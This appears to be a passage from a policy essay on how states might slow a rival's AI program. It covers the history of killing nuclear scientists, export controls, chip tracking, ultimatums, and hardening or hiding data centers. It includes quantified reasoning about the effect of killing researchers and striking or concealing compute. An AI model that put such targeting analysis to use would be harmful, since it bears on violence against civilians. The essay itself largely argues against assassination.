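In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, partly from interviews with American bomb designers, that designing nuclear weapons takes judgement that people acquire only by working with experienced designers. On their account, a country that stopped training new designers could eventually lose the ability to design the weapons. They were writing about disarmament, but their argument also implies that a program may recover more easily from losing its machines than from losing the people who understand them.

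*Israel Aims To Make Iran’s Nuclear Program a…*, from the Washington think tank AFPC, applies similar reasoning to Iran. Bombs cannot destroy knowledge, so Iran's leaders saw their many specialists as a guarantee that the program would recover from any air strike. Israel therefore had a growing interest in weakening that guarantee.

Supporters also hope to frighten other scientists away. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by two political scientists, draws on nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists. In one, Israeli agents allegedly bombed an Italian engineer's home in 1980 as a warning to Europeans helping Iraq.

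The damage from losing researchers depends on how many people share each skill. Suppose a program needs 50 different skills and loses a fifth of its staff at random. If only one person has each skill, the program can expect to lose ten skills. If two people have each skill, the expected loss is 50 × 0.2², or two skills, and with three people it is less than one. The tactic should therefore work best against a small, new program, and training a second person in every skill is an easy defence.

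### From Heisenberg to Egypt's rocket engineers

During the Second World War, the Allies came close to killing Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear project. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, attributes the plot to desperation. The plot began in 1942, when two physicists on the Allied side suggested kidnapping Heisenberg in Switzerland. Officials ignored them until late 1943, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought General Groves a sketch that Heisenberg had given him. The sketch most likely showed a reactor. Robert Oppenheimer assured Groves that it was not a workable weapon, but Groves took it as evidence of a German bomb program.

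In December 1944, American intelligence sent an agent, Moe Berg, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that a German bomb was nearly ready. Heisenberg gave no such sign, so Berg left him alone.

Killing Heisenberg would have gained the Allies nothing, because Germany had already decided against building a bomb. Several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with Heisenberg, but according to Tobey they tended to overestimate his role. A government today would probably know less about a rival's researchers than those scientists knew about Heisenberg.

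In August 1943 Britain attacked German rocket engineers by bombing the housing estate at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, where the developers of the V-2 rocket lived. The raid killed an important engine designer and several hundred other people, most of them foreign forced labourers. Most estimates of the delay to the V-2 program are about two months or less.

Egypt's rocket program of the early 1960s looked easier to stop because it depended on a small group of German experts. In 1962 Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, killed Heinz Krug, whose German company bought parts for the program, and tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist. Israeli agents also sent letter bombs and threatened engineers' families. Swiss police arrested two people over one of these threats in 1963, and the scandal contributed to the resignation of the Mossad's director.

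Many of the engineers stayed in Egypt anyway. Israel then turned to West Germany, which helped draw them home with well-paid jobs, according to the journalist Ronen Bergman's *Rise and Kill First* (2018), a history of Israeli assassinations. The program fell apart after they left. The threats may have made the job offers more attractive, but threats alone had not been enough.

Later killings had mixed results. In June 1980, an unidentified attacker beat Yahia El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear program, to death in a Paris hotel room. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor a year later, so his death had evidently not stopped the project. The 1990 murder of Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer who was designing a giant gun for Iraq, probably had more effect. Work on the gun ended soon after his death, though British customs officers also seized parts of the barrel within weeks.

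### The killings in Iran

Iran has lost more nuclear scientists to targeted killings than any other country in recent decades. Law in Action's *How to Kill Scientists and Get Away with It* counts five deaths between 2010 and 2020, for which Israel has neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. Georgia Tech's article counts ten between 2007 and the start of the June 2025 war. The counts differ partly because some cases are unclear, such as that of a nuclear physicist whose death from gas poisoning in 2007 may have been an accident.

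The first wave of killings did not stop Iran's program from growing. The main enrichment plant had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009, and Iran had about 19,000 in total by the time it agreed to limits in 2013. The program might have grown even faster without the killings.

In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leader of Iran's suspended weapons work, with a remotely operated machine gun. The *Washington Post* reported that his death would have little effect on the current program. Iran's parliament responded within days by passing a law that required enrichment to 20%, and Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021. Perkovich (2020) argued in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?* that the killing had less to do with preventing a bomb than with causing trouble between Tehran and the incoming Biden administration.

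The attack of 13 June 2025 was much larger. Israel struck many scientists almost simultaneously to keep them from going into hiding, and at least 14 are believed to have died. One was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a car bomb in 2010 and later led Iran's atomic energy agency. A drone killed another scientist in a supposed safe house a week later. This time Israel claimed responsibility immediately and called the deaths a significant blow to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

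That claim is hard to test because Israel was also bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and fear of more bombing might have kept Iran from repairing them even if every scientist had lived. Political scientists at Georgia Tech doubt that killings alone would destroy a program, since Iran may have thousands of other nuclear scientists. They also warn that turning scientists into martyrs can increase public support for a nuclear program.

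Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, considered the benefits of such killings "modest at best" even before most of these events. A nuclear program has hundreds of important people, and a country with enough scientists to run one can usually replace several of them. The attacker also has to predict whose skills the program will need next. As a program matures, engineers and technicians may become more important than the famous physicists who started it.

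The killings also give the targeted country a reason to hide its staff from inspectors and refuse a negotiated settlement, and they may bring retaliation. In February 2012, a month after another Iranian scientist was killed, attackers put bombs on Israeli diplomats' cars in New Delhi and Tbilisi, and Israel blamed Iran.

Tobey accepts that a government with no hope of a diplomatic solution may count even a delay as a victory. Secret killings are also easier to deny than air strikes, so they may carry less risk of war. Supporters can argue that five deaths over a decade were too few to test the idea fairly in such a large workforce, and that the 2025 attack was a fairer test. But an attack on that scale gives up most of the secrecy that made the tactic attractive.

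### How AI research differs

AI also relies on relatively few experts. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that Meta offered many OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Frazier also notes that only about 200 researchers led the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress, and that about 50 of them had spent time at American institutions. He suggests, without endorsing the idea, that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by impeding their return to China. That would still have left about 150 of the researchers at work.

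Resignations show what a laboratory loses when people leave better than salaries do. In 2021 a group of senior researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which had a competitive model within about two years. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and it stayed among the leaders after many more senior people left in 2024. The researchers took valuable knowledge with them, but enough remained at OpenAI for work to continue. Killings would disrupt a laboratory more than resignations do, because the victims could not hand over their work and their colleagues might be too frightened to come in.

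AI knowledge is also spread across competing companies whose staff change jobs and publish papers. China's best open-weight models come from several laboratories, so crippling one would delay that company much more than it would delay China. The other laboratories could hire its surviving staff. This makes AI a poorer target than Egypt's rocket program, whose foreign experts had no obvious replacements.

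Targeting researchers would be even less effective if AI systems did part of the research. Suppose a laboratory's researchers need ten months to finish a project. If the laboratory lost a fifth of them, the rest would need 12.5 months, a delay of 2.5 months. If AI systems did half the work, the same loss would add only 1.25 months. The exception would be a laboratory where a handful of people decided what all the AI systems worked on, since losing them could delay everything else.

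A delay of one or two months has some value to a leader that is only seven months ahead, but the harm from retaliation could easily outweigh it. American researchers are exposed too. Frazier imagines an attack on a few AI experts at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area, after which others stop going to work, leave the field or move to a country that protects them better. A leader that relies on foreign talent would be especially vulnerable. If the United States killed researchers in China, many Chinese researchers in American laboratories might no longer want to work there.

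### The law and the moral objection

In peacetime, sending agents to kill a foreign scientist is murder under the law of the scientist's country and violates that country's sovereignty. A research project is not an imminent attack, so a government would struggle to justify the killing as self-defence. A standing executive order also forbids US government employees to take part in assassination.

In wartime, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In its 2009 guidance on that rule, the International Committee of the Red Cross treated weapons research as generally too indirect to count. Some experts it consulted doubted that this could hold for people whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. A government that believed AGI would decide the next war could try to make the same argument about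 AI researchers.

Frazier considers the legal status of AI experts unclear, partly because many work for private companies that sell to both civilians and armed forces. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. China is a party to the protocol, but the United States is not.

The moral objection is that scientists are civilians who threaten nobody with immediate violence and usually obey their own country's laws. Tobey argues that the world would be more dangerous and less just if every state felt free to kill foreigners who improve their country's military capabilities. Physics World adds that science depends on the free exchange of ideas, which cannot survive unless scientists are protected as civilians.

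Killing a few experts may take fewer lives than an air raid like the one on Vemork, but the June 2025 attacks on Iranian scientists hit homes and also killed relatives and neighbours. Someone who knowingly builds a weapon for an aggressor arguably bears more responsibility for the war than a conscript does. This is a serious argument for targeting a bomb designer, but it applies only weakly to most AI researchers, because their models also write software and answer medical questions. A leader who fears carelessly built AI might even kill the people who were trying to make the rival's AI safe.

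Tobey expects governments that fear for their survival to disregard law and ethics, though he stresses that he is predicting this, not defending it.

### Recruitment, visas and defection

Hiring a rival's researchers would shift the balance more than killing them, because the leader gains the researchers the rival loses. If the leader has 100 top researchers and the rival has 50, hiring five of the rival's raises the ratio from 2 to 2.33, while killing five raises it to 2.22. Hiring is also legal and unlikely to start a war. Even at $100 million each, hiring 50 researchers would cost $5 billion, less than the cost of the buildings at Huawei's Horinger site.

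Governments have found it harder to arrange defections from secret programs. In 2007 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that a CIA effort to persuade experts and officials to leave Iran's nuclear program had produced only a handful of defectors. Most AI researchers are easier to reach because they work for companies and publish under their own names.

Keeping foreign researchers out can slow a rival's program or help it. In 1955 the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom it suspected of communist sympathies, and he went on to lead China's missile program. Refusing visas to Chinese AI researchers may stop some of them from taking American methods home, but it also keeps them available to work in Chinese laboratories.

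### China's limits on travel

China has begun to restrict foreign travel by AI researchers at private firms. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Such rules had long applied to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. Officials now decide whom to restrict partly by their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, some researchers also have to surrender their passports to their employers.

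The controls tightened on September 15, when a regulation issued in July by China's cabinet, the State Council (2026), took effect. It allows ministries to stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The clause sets no maximum length for such a ban. The lawyers Song and Guan point out that it applies only to people who have committed a violation, so working at an AI company is not sufficient grounds.

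Two weeks later, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. It was unclear how many families the requirement covered.

These measures seem aimed mainly at leaks and recruitment. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) links the September rules to official concern about technology exports. That concern had already led China to block Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots. The measures would also keep some researchers out of reach of foreign agents abroad, but they would do little against an attack inside China.

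Frazier proposes a voluntary program to protect American experts. It borrows from witness protection, which costs a little more than $80,000 per person a year, and it could include bodyguards or help moving to a safer city. He warns that an expert's own government can be the greater danger, citing the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, whom Soviet officials seized in 1940. Hecker and Milani write in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that Iran's nuclear scientists have faced assassins as well as prison and intimidation by their own state.

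China's restrictions could slow its own program. Bloomberg notes that they may make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and keep staff, and that engineers with international ambitions may leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. The United States would benefit from such departures only if it let those engineers in.

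## Could a leader stop a rival by withholding chips or demanding a halt?

A leader can also try to slow a rival without attacking anything. It can withhold chips and other supplies, as the United States has done to China since 2022, or demand a halt and threaten to punish a refusal. Withholding supplies takes years to have much effect. An ultimatum could work in days, but governments refuse more often than they give in.

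### How American export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets a performance level above which a company needs a licence to send a chip to China. BIS issued its first broad rules on 7 October 2022, covering both advanced chips and the machines for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, which is why TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020.

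Export controls on chipmaking machines limit the chips China can make for itself. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted some older equipment too. SMIC still makes Huawei's AI chips on older machines, but it needs more steps per chip and has to throw away more chips. The machines also need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so a leader could slowly reduce the output of existing plants by withdrawing both.

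American policy on chip sales to China has gone back and forth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) loosened it, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. The seller has to show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers have received. If Americans had bought a million H200s, China could buy up to 500,000, which would have about six times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site.

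Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. They used the chips over the internet while the hardware stayed in a country such as Malaysia. BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count as one. BIS also extended its licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American customers.

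Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off. The word "knows" leaves some room for evasion, because a Chinese company can use a foreign one to hide its involvement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already issued guidance in May that exporters needed licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

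Congress may soon tighten the rules again. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, described plans to add three bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would, for at least 18 months, ban sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to have a way to confirm their location. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, removing the last major obstacle to including them.

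### What the controls have achieved

China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and Huawei makes less than 4% as much as Nvidia. Export controls are probably a large part of the reason. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said his company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

The controls would have done more if fewer chips had got past them. The Justice Department has charged people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. If an H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, that is enough power for roughly a million of them, or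 13 sites like Horinger. Enforcement is now a political issue. House Democrats want records of an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

The rental rule already seems to be having an effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The firm thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and using foreign data centers to run them for customers. They would then do more of their most important work on the chips China finds hardest to get.

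A ban on chip sales can delay a rival as much as a bombing campaign. Suppose China's stock of compute would double every nine months without a ban. If a ban keeps out half of the new chips, the stock takes about 14 months to double, five months longer. Destroying half of China's existing chips while deliveries continued would delay that doubling by only about three months. A ban carries far less risk of war, but it can't stop a training run on chips China already has.

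The controls' effect on Chinese models is much harder to judge. Those models trailed American ones by only seven months on average, but with free access to Nvidia's chips they might have trailed by less, or even led. The controls also gave Huawei a protected market, because Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips had to buy Huawei's. A leader that expects AGI within two years can mostly ignore this drawback, since Huawei can't catch up by then, but it matters much more if the contest lasts ten years.

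### Chips that report their location or switch off

Chips that could prove their location would be harder to smuggle. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between Singapore and Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres apart, takes at least 45 milliseconds. A chip that answers a Singapore server in five milliseconds therefore can't be in Beijing. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

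A slow answer proves much less, because busy networks cause delays too. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, and then the authorities know it is missing but not where it went. That would still help investigators, who now often learn of a diversion long after it happens.

The Chip Security Act would accept inspections or company statements in place of these signals. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July 2025, left the Commerce Department to write the standards. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for American chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*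 (2026).

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that tracking would let American companies export more, because officials could approve sales without fearing the chips would end up in China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the new features could give hackers a way into American computers. Both may be right. A feature that only answers timing signals adds a fairly small risk, much smaller than the risk from one that can shut the chip down.

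The Chip Security Act is about location, but *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, goes further and discusses chips that need regularly renewed operating licences. A leader could stop a rival's imported chips by not renewing the licences. This would be quicker than an embargo and would destroy nothing. It would not affect older chips or Huawei's own, and engineers with physical access to a chip and plenty of time might bypass the licence check. The rival would also know about the licence requirement before it bought the chips.

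China has already reacted to the suspicion of such a feature. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch, and nobody has publicly shown that the H20 has one. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's sales of the chip fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. American licensing delays account for part of the fall, but the episode suggests that China would rather do without some chips than depend on ones it thinks Washington can control.

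### Rare earths and the limits of denial

China can withhold supplies too. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began restricting exports of some rare earths, and the following month Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it ran short of magnets.

Late that September, the US extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In October, China greatly widened its export controls on rare earths and added controls on industrial diamonds and battery technology. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the US suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), and China paused its October measures for a year.

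China has since extended that pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that restrictions on other minerals are suspended until 27 January. China let that second extension go ahead only days after the American rental rule took effect, so the rule did not end the truce. The three bills might still end it. China denounced them in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

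Withholding chips also uses up leverage, because a supplier can threaten to cut off only what the rival still buys. Some American officials have defended chip sales to China partly by arguing that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A government that expected to make demands of China later would have a reason to keep selling, but those sales would strengthen China's program in the meantime.

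### Why "stop" is harder to enforce than "do not start"

A government that wants to deter a rival can announce what it will punish and then wait. The rival complies by doing nothing, and it can say that it never intended to act. A government that wants to compel a rival has to set a deadline, because a demand without one is easy to ignore. Schelling pointed out that compliance is impossible if the deadline is too short and unnecessary if it is too long. To comply, the rival has to give way visibly and abandon something it has already paid for.

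The United States and China already have large AI programs, so most threats either could make against the other's program would now aim to make it stop or change something it is already doing (compellence). Deterrence is still possible for steps neither has taken, such as handing control of AI research entirely to AI systems.

The political scientist Todd Sechser collected 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. He found that about 41% of the threats succeeded. In a later study with Matthew Fuhrmann that used a stricter definition of success, nuclear-armed states succeeded in about 20% of cases and other states in about 32%. Nuclear weapons did not seem to help much, perhaps because nobody believed that a government would use them over an ordinary dispute.

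These figures don't prove that compellence is harder than deterrence, since successful deterrence often can't be observed and counted. They also cover demands of every size, and governments choose when to make a threat. A demand that a great power give up a program it considers vital to its future would probably succeed less often than average.

Sechser suggested in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that a state's strength can make its threats fail. The target knows that a powerful state can easily come back with another demand, so it may fight over something small to show that it won't be an easy victim next time. On this account, a leader with a large AI advantage would find it easier to punish China for refusing but harder to convince it that one concession would be enough.

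### The Baruch Plan and Libya

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new UN atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

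Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs. Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

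Baruch's plan was closer to an offer than an ultimatum, because he did not threaten to attack anyone. A threat would have made the problem of who goes first more obvious, and it would have been hard to believe because the American military was weak at the time.

Libya did give up its program. The country had been under sanctions for years, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted to end its isolation. Libyan officials approached Britain in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, and secret talks with Britain and the United States followed. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which showed how much they knew. Gaddafi renounced nuclear and chemical weapons in December, and within weeks an American plane flew equipment out of the country. Washington lifted most sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

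Historians disagree about whether the threat of force or years of sanctions and diplomacy mattered more. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), stress that the United States and Britain demanded changes to Libya's policies without insisting on replacing its government. Gaddafi also gave up little in return for money and recognition. Libya had bought many parts but could barely operate them, so the program might never have worked.

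The bargain lasted less than eight years. In 2011 NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. NATO's reasons were unrelated to his old nuclear program, but a nuclear weapon might have deterred the attack. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 agreement as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Any government that now receives a similar offer can cite Gaddafi's fate as a reason to refuse.

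### An ultimatum to halt frontier training

Suppose Washington believed that China was close to superintelligence and told it to halt frontier training within 30 days or face strikes on its data centers. CNAS divides the arrival of AGI into four phases, and such a demand would fit best in the phase when one state is about to reach AGI. Washington might not know when that phase had begun.

American officials would first have to say what "frontier training" meant.

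| Demand | What the leader could check from outside | What the rival could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of computing | Very little | Improve its algorithms, use existing models for research, train just below the limit |
| No more than a set number of chips at one site | Some of it, from satellite images and power use | Link several smaller sites |
| No new data centers or chip plants | Most of it, from satellite images | Train on the chips it already has |

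The demands that are easiest to check do the least to stop a training run already under way. Satellite images can show roughly how large a data center is, as at Horinger, but the building looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

A limit of 10^26 operations per training run, the level at which a 2023 American executive order required companies to report a run, would be hard to monitor. An H100 working at a realistic 40% of its maximum speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a site with Horinger's estimated capacity could reach the limit in about five weeks. A site with 10,000 H100s would need less than ten months, and there are far more sites of that size to watch.

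The limit would also have to fall over time. If algorithms became twice as efficient every six months, a training run of 10^26 operations two years from now would achieve what takes 16 times as many operations today. Unless China accepted a stricter limit every year, the halt would become less effective.

To check a halt properly, Washington would need inspectors in Chinese data centers or chip records that neither side could falsify. China could reasonably fear that inspectors would steal its model weights or choose targets for a later attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, American aircraft could photograph the missiles, and Soviet crews uncovered them on the decks of departing ships so the Americans could count them. A laboratory that deletes its best model has no comparable way to prove it kept no copy.

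China would also ask what it would get for complying. If it halted for a year while American companies carried on, a seven-month American lead would grow to 19 months, and the United States would be better able to attack or make new demands. President Kennedy gave the Soviet Union much more in 1962, when he promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. An equivalent offer on AI might include a halt in American training, but the leader would then lose much of what it hoped to gain from the ultimatum. A leader motivated by safety could accept that loss more easily than one that wanted a monopoly.

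A promise not to attack matters as much as the threat. Suppose that a halt costs the rival S and an attack would cost it H. The chance of an attack is q if the rival refuses and a if it complies. The rival does better by complying only if

S < (q − a) × H

If S is 0.3, H is 1, q is 50% and a is 10%, the rival does better by complying, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. If the rival believes that a, the chance of an attack even after it complies, is 30%, the 0.4 falls to 0.2 and it refuses, although the threat is as strong as before. Fear of another demand can also make it refuse. If a is 10% but the rival expects a 50% chance of a second demand that would cause the same loss as the first, its expected loss from complying rises from 0.3 to 0.45, and it refuses because this is more than 0.4.

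China has good reason to expect further demands. American controls began with advanced chips and chipmaking machines in 2022 and have since spread to memory, foreign subsidiaries and rented computers. American officials would describe this as closing loopholes. Chinese officials ordered to halt training would probably expect an order to surrender their chips next.

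## Can hardening, dispersal or concealment protect AI compute?

A government that fears an attack on its AI program can harden its data centers, spread its chips over many sites, or hide them. Until 2026, data center owners worried mostly about hackers and paid little attention to drones and missiles, as the Atlantic Council analyst Ginger Matchett points out in Egypt Independent (2026). Iran's attacks on Amazon in March changed that. In early October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that those buildings housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which ran on Nvidia chips that Russia can't easily replace. Days later, Ukraine hit another Russian data center that was still under construction.

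### Hardening

The United Arab Emirates has the most detailed known plan for hardening AI data centers. It had intended to build a single 5-gigawatt campus of about ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials are rethinking this because of the Iran war and are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling, jamming equipment, and interceptors for drones and missiles. The most sensitive computers, such as those holding military data, might go inside a mountain. The $30 billion first phase will probably continue on schedule with some changes.

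Burying a data center roughly doubles the cost of the building, according to a bunker company quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. An underground concrete shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers, about $100 million more than a building above ground. If it held 20,000 chips at about $30,000 each, the chips would cost $600 million, six times the extra cost of building underground. These figures are rough, since most of the company's customers want smaller bunkers.

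Time is a bigger obstacle to hardening than money. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every nine months, and building bunkers for all the chips it has today takes two years. By the time the bunkers are ready, the stock will have grown more than sixfold, and the bunkers will have room for only about 16% of it.

A deep bunker protects against some attackers but not others. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, beyond the reach of Israel's bombs, but in June 2025 American aircraft dropped 12 of the largest bunker-busting bombs on it. Burial would therefore protect an American laboratory from China better than it would protect a Chinese laboratory from the United States. A buried data center also needs continuous power and cooling, so an attacker can target its cables and vents.

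Air defences work best against small attacks. If they stop 90% of incoming drones, an average of one will get through in an attack of ten, and five in an attack of 50. Russia has one of the world's largest air defence networks and still lost the use of the Yandex sites.

### Dispersal

Spreading chips over more sites reduces the share an attacker can destroy. Suppose an attacker can destroy ten sites, the defender divides its chips equally among its sites, and new deliveries double the stock every nine months.

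| Number of sites | Share of chips lost | Months to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 9.0 |
| 20 | 50% | 5.3 |
| 50 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.2 |

Training one model across distant sites is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging updates. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produces about 16 trillion bits of updates, which take 160 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second. If each training step needs 20 seconds of computing and is followed by an exchange, the run takes nine times as long as the computing alone. Exchanging updates only once every 500 steps cuts the added time to less than 2%.

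Exchanging updates so rarely could make a model worse, but in *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models in eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, and the models performed about as well as normally trained ones. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on chips spread over three continents. The chips spent 83% of their time computing, or 96% when all of them were in the United States. At 83%, a run that would otherwise take 100 days takes about 120.

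Those models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the method may work less well at larger scale. But companies can also pay for much faster links. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centers. Some AI work needs little communication between sites. A laboratory can have a model attempt thousands of problems at separate sites and then train it on the successful attempts, or run automated researchers wherever it has chips.

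Dispersal also requires separate staff, power connections and guards for each site, and the links between sites give hackers more ways in, whereas a single site can keep its training network off the internet. Dispersing data centers does not protect the few plants that make the chips.

### Concealment

Large data centers are hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, so it needs high-voltage lines and extensive cooling equipment, which satellites can see, as at Horinger. Burying the site would hide the building but not the vents, and satellites could watch the excavation. Sales figures, customs records and the people who install the hardware can also reveal chip purchases.

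Russia is considering camouflage for its data centers and might move some underground (Cawley, 2026, *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*). Camouflage may confuse a drone that looks for its target from the air, but it does little against an attacker who recorded the building's coordinates during construction.

Small sites are much easier to hide. A thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,200 American homes, and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. A hundred such sites could hold as many chips as one very large data center. A government could also hide AI work in commercial data centers, but an attacker might then bomb computers that banks and hospitals also use. Armed forces already take this risk. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Ukraine runs its battlefield management system on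 a public cloud and that Maven, an American military AI system, uses Amazon's cloud.

Secrecy can provoke an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a state that knows its rival has begun hiding AI projects and wrongly concludes that a particular data center is training the most advanced model yet. It might then fire missiles at the site, risking nuclear war. Hiding a program protects it from attack if nobody suspects it exists, but a rival that knows about the program and can't find it has reason to assume the worst.

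### Mueller's three approaches and the Rideout strategy

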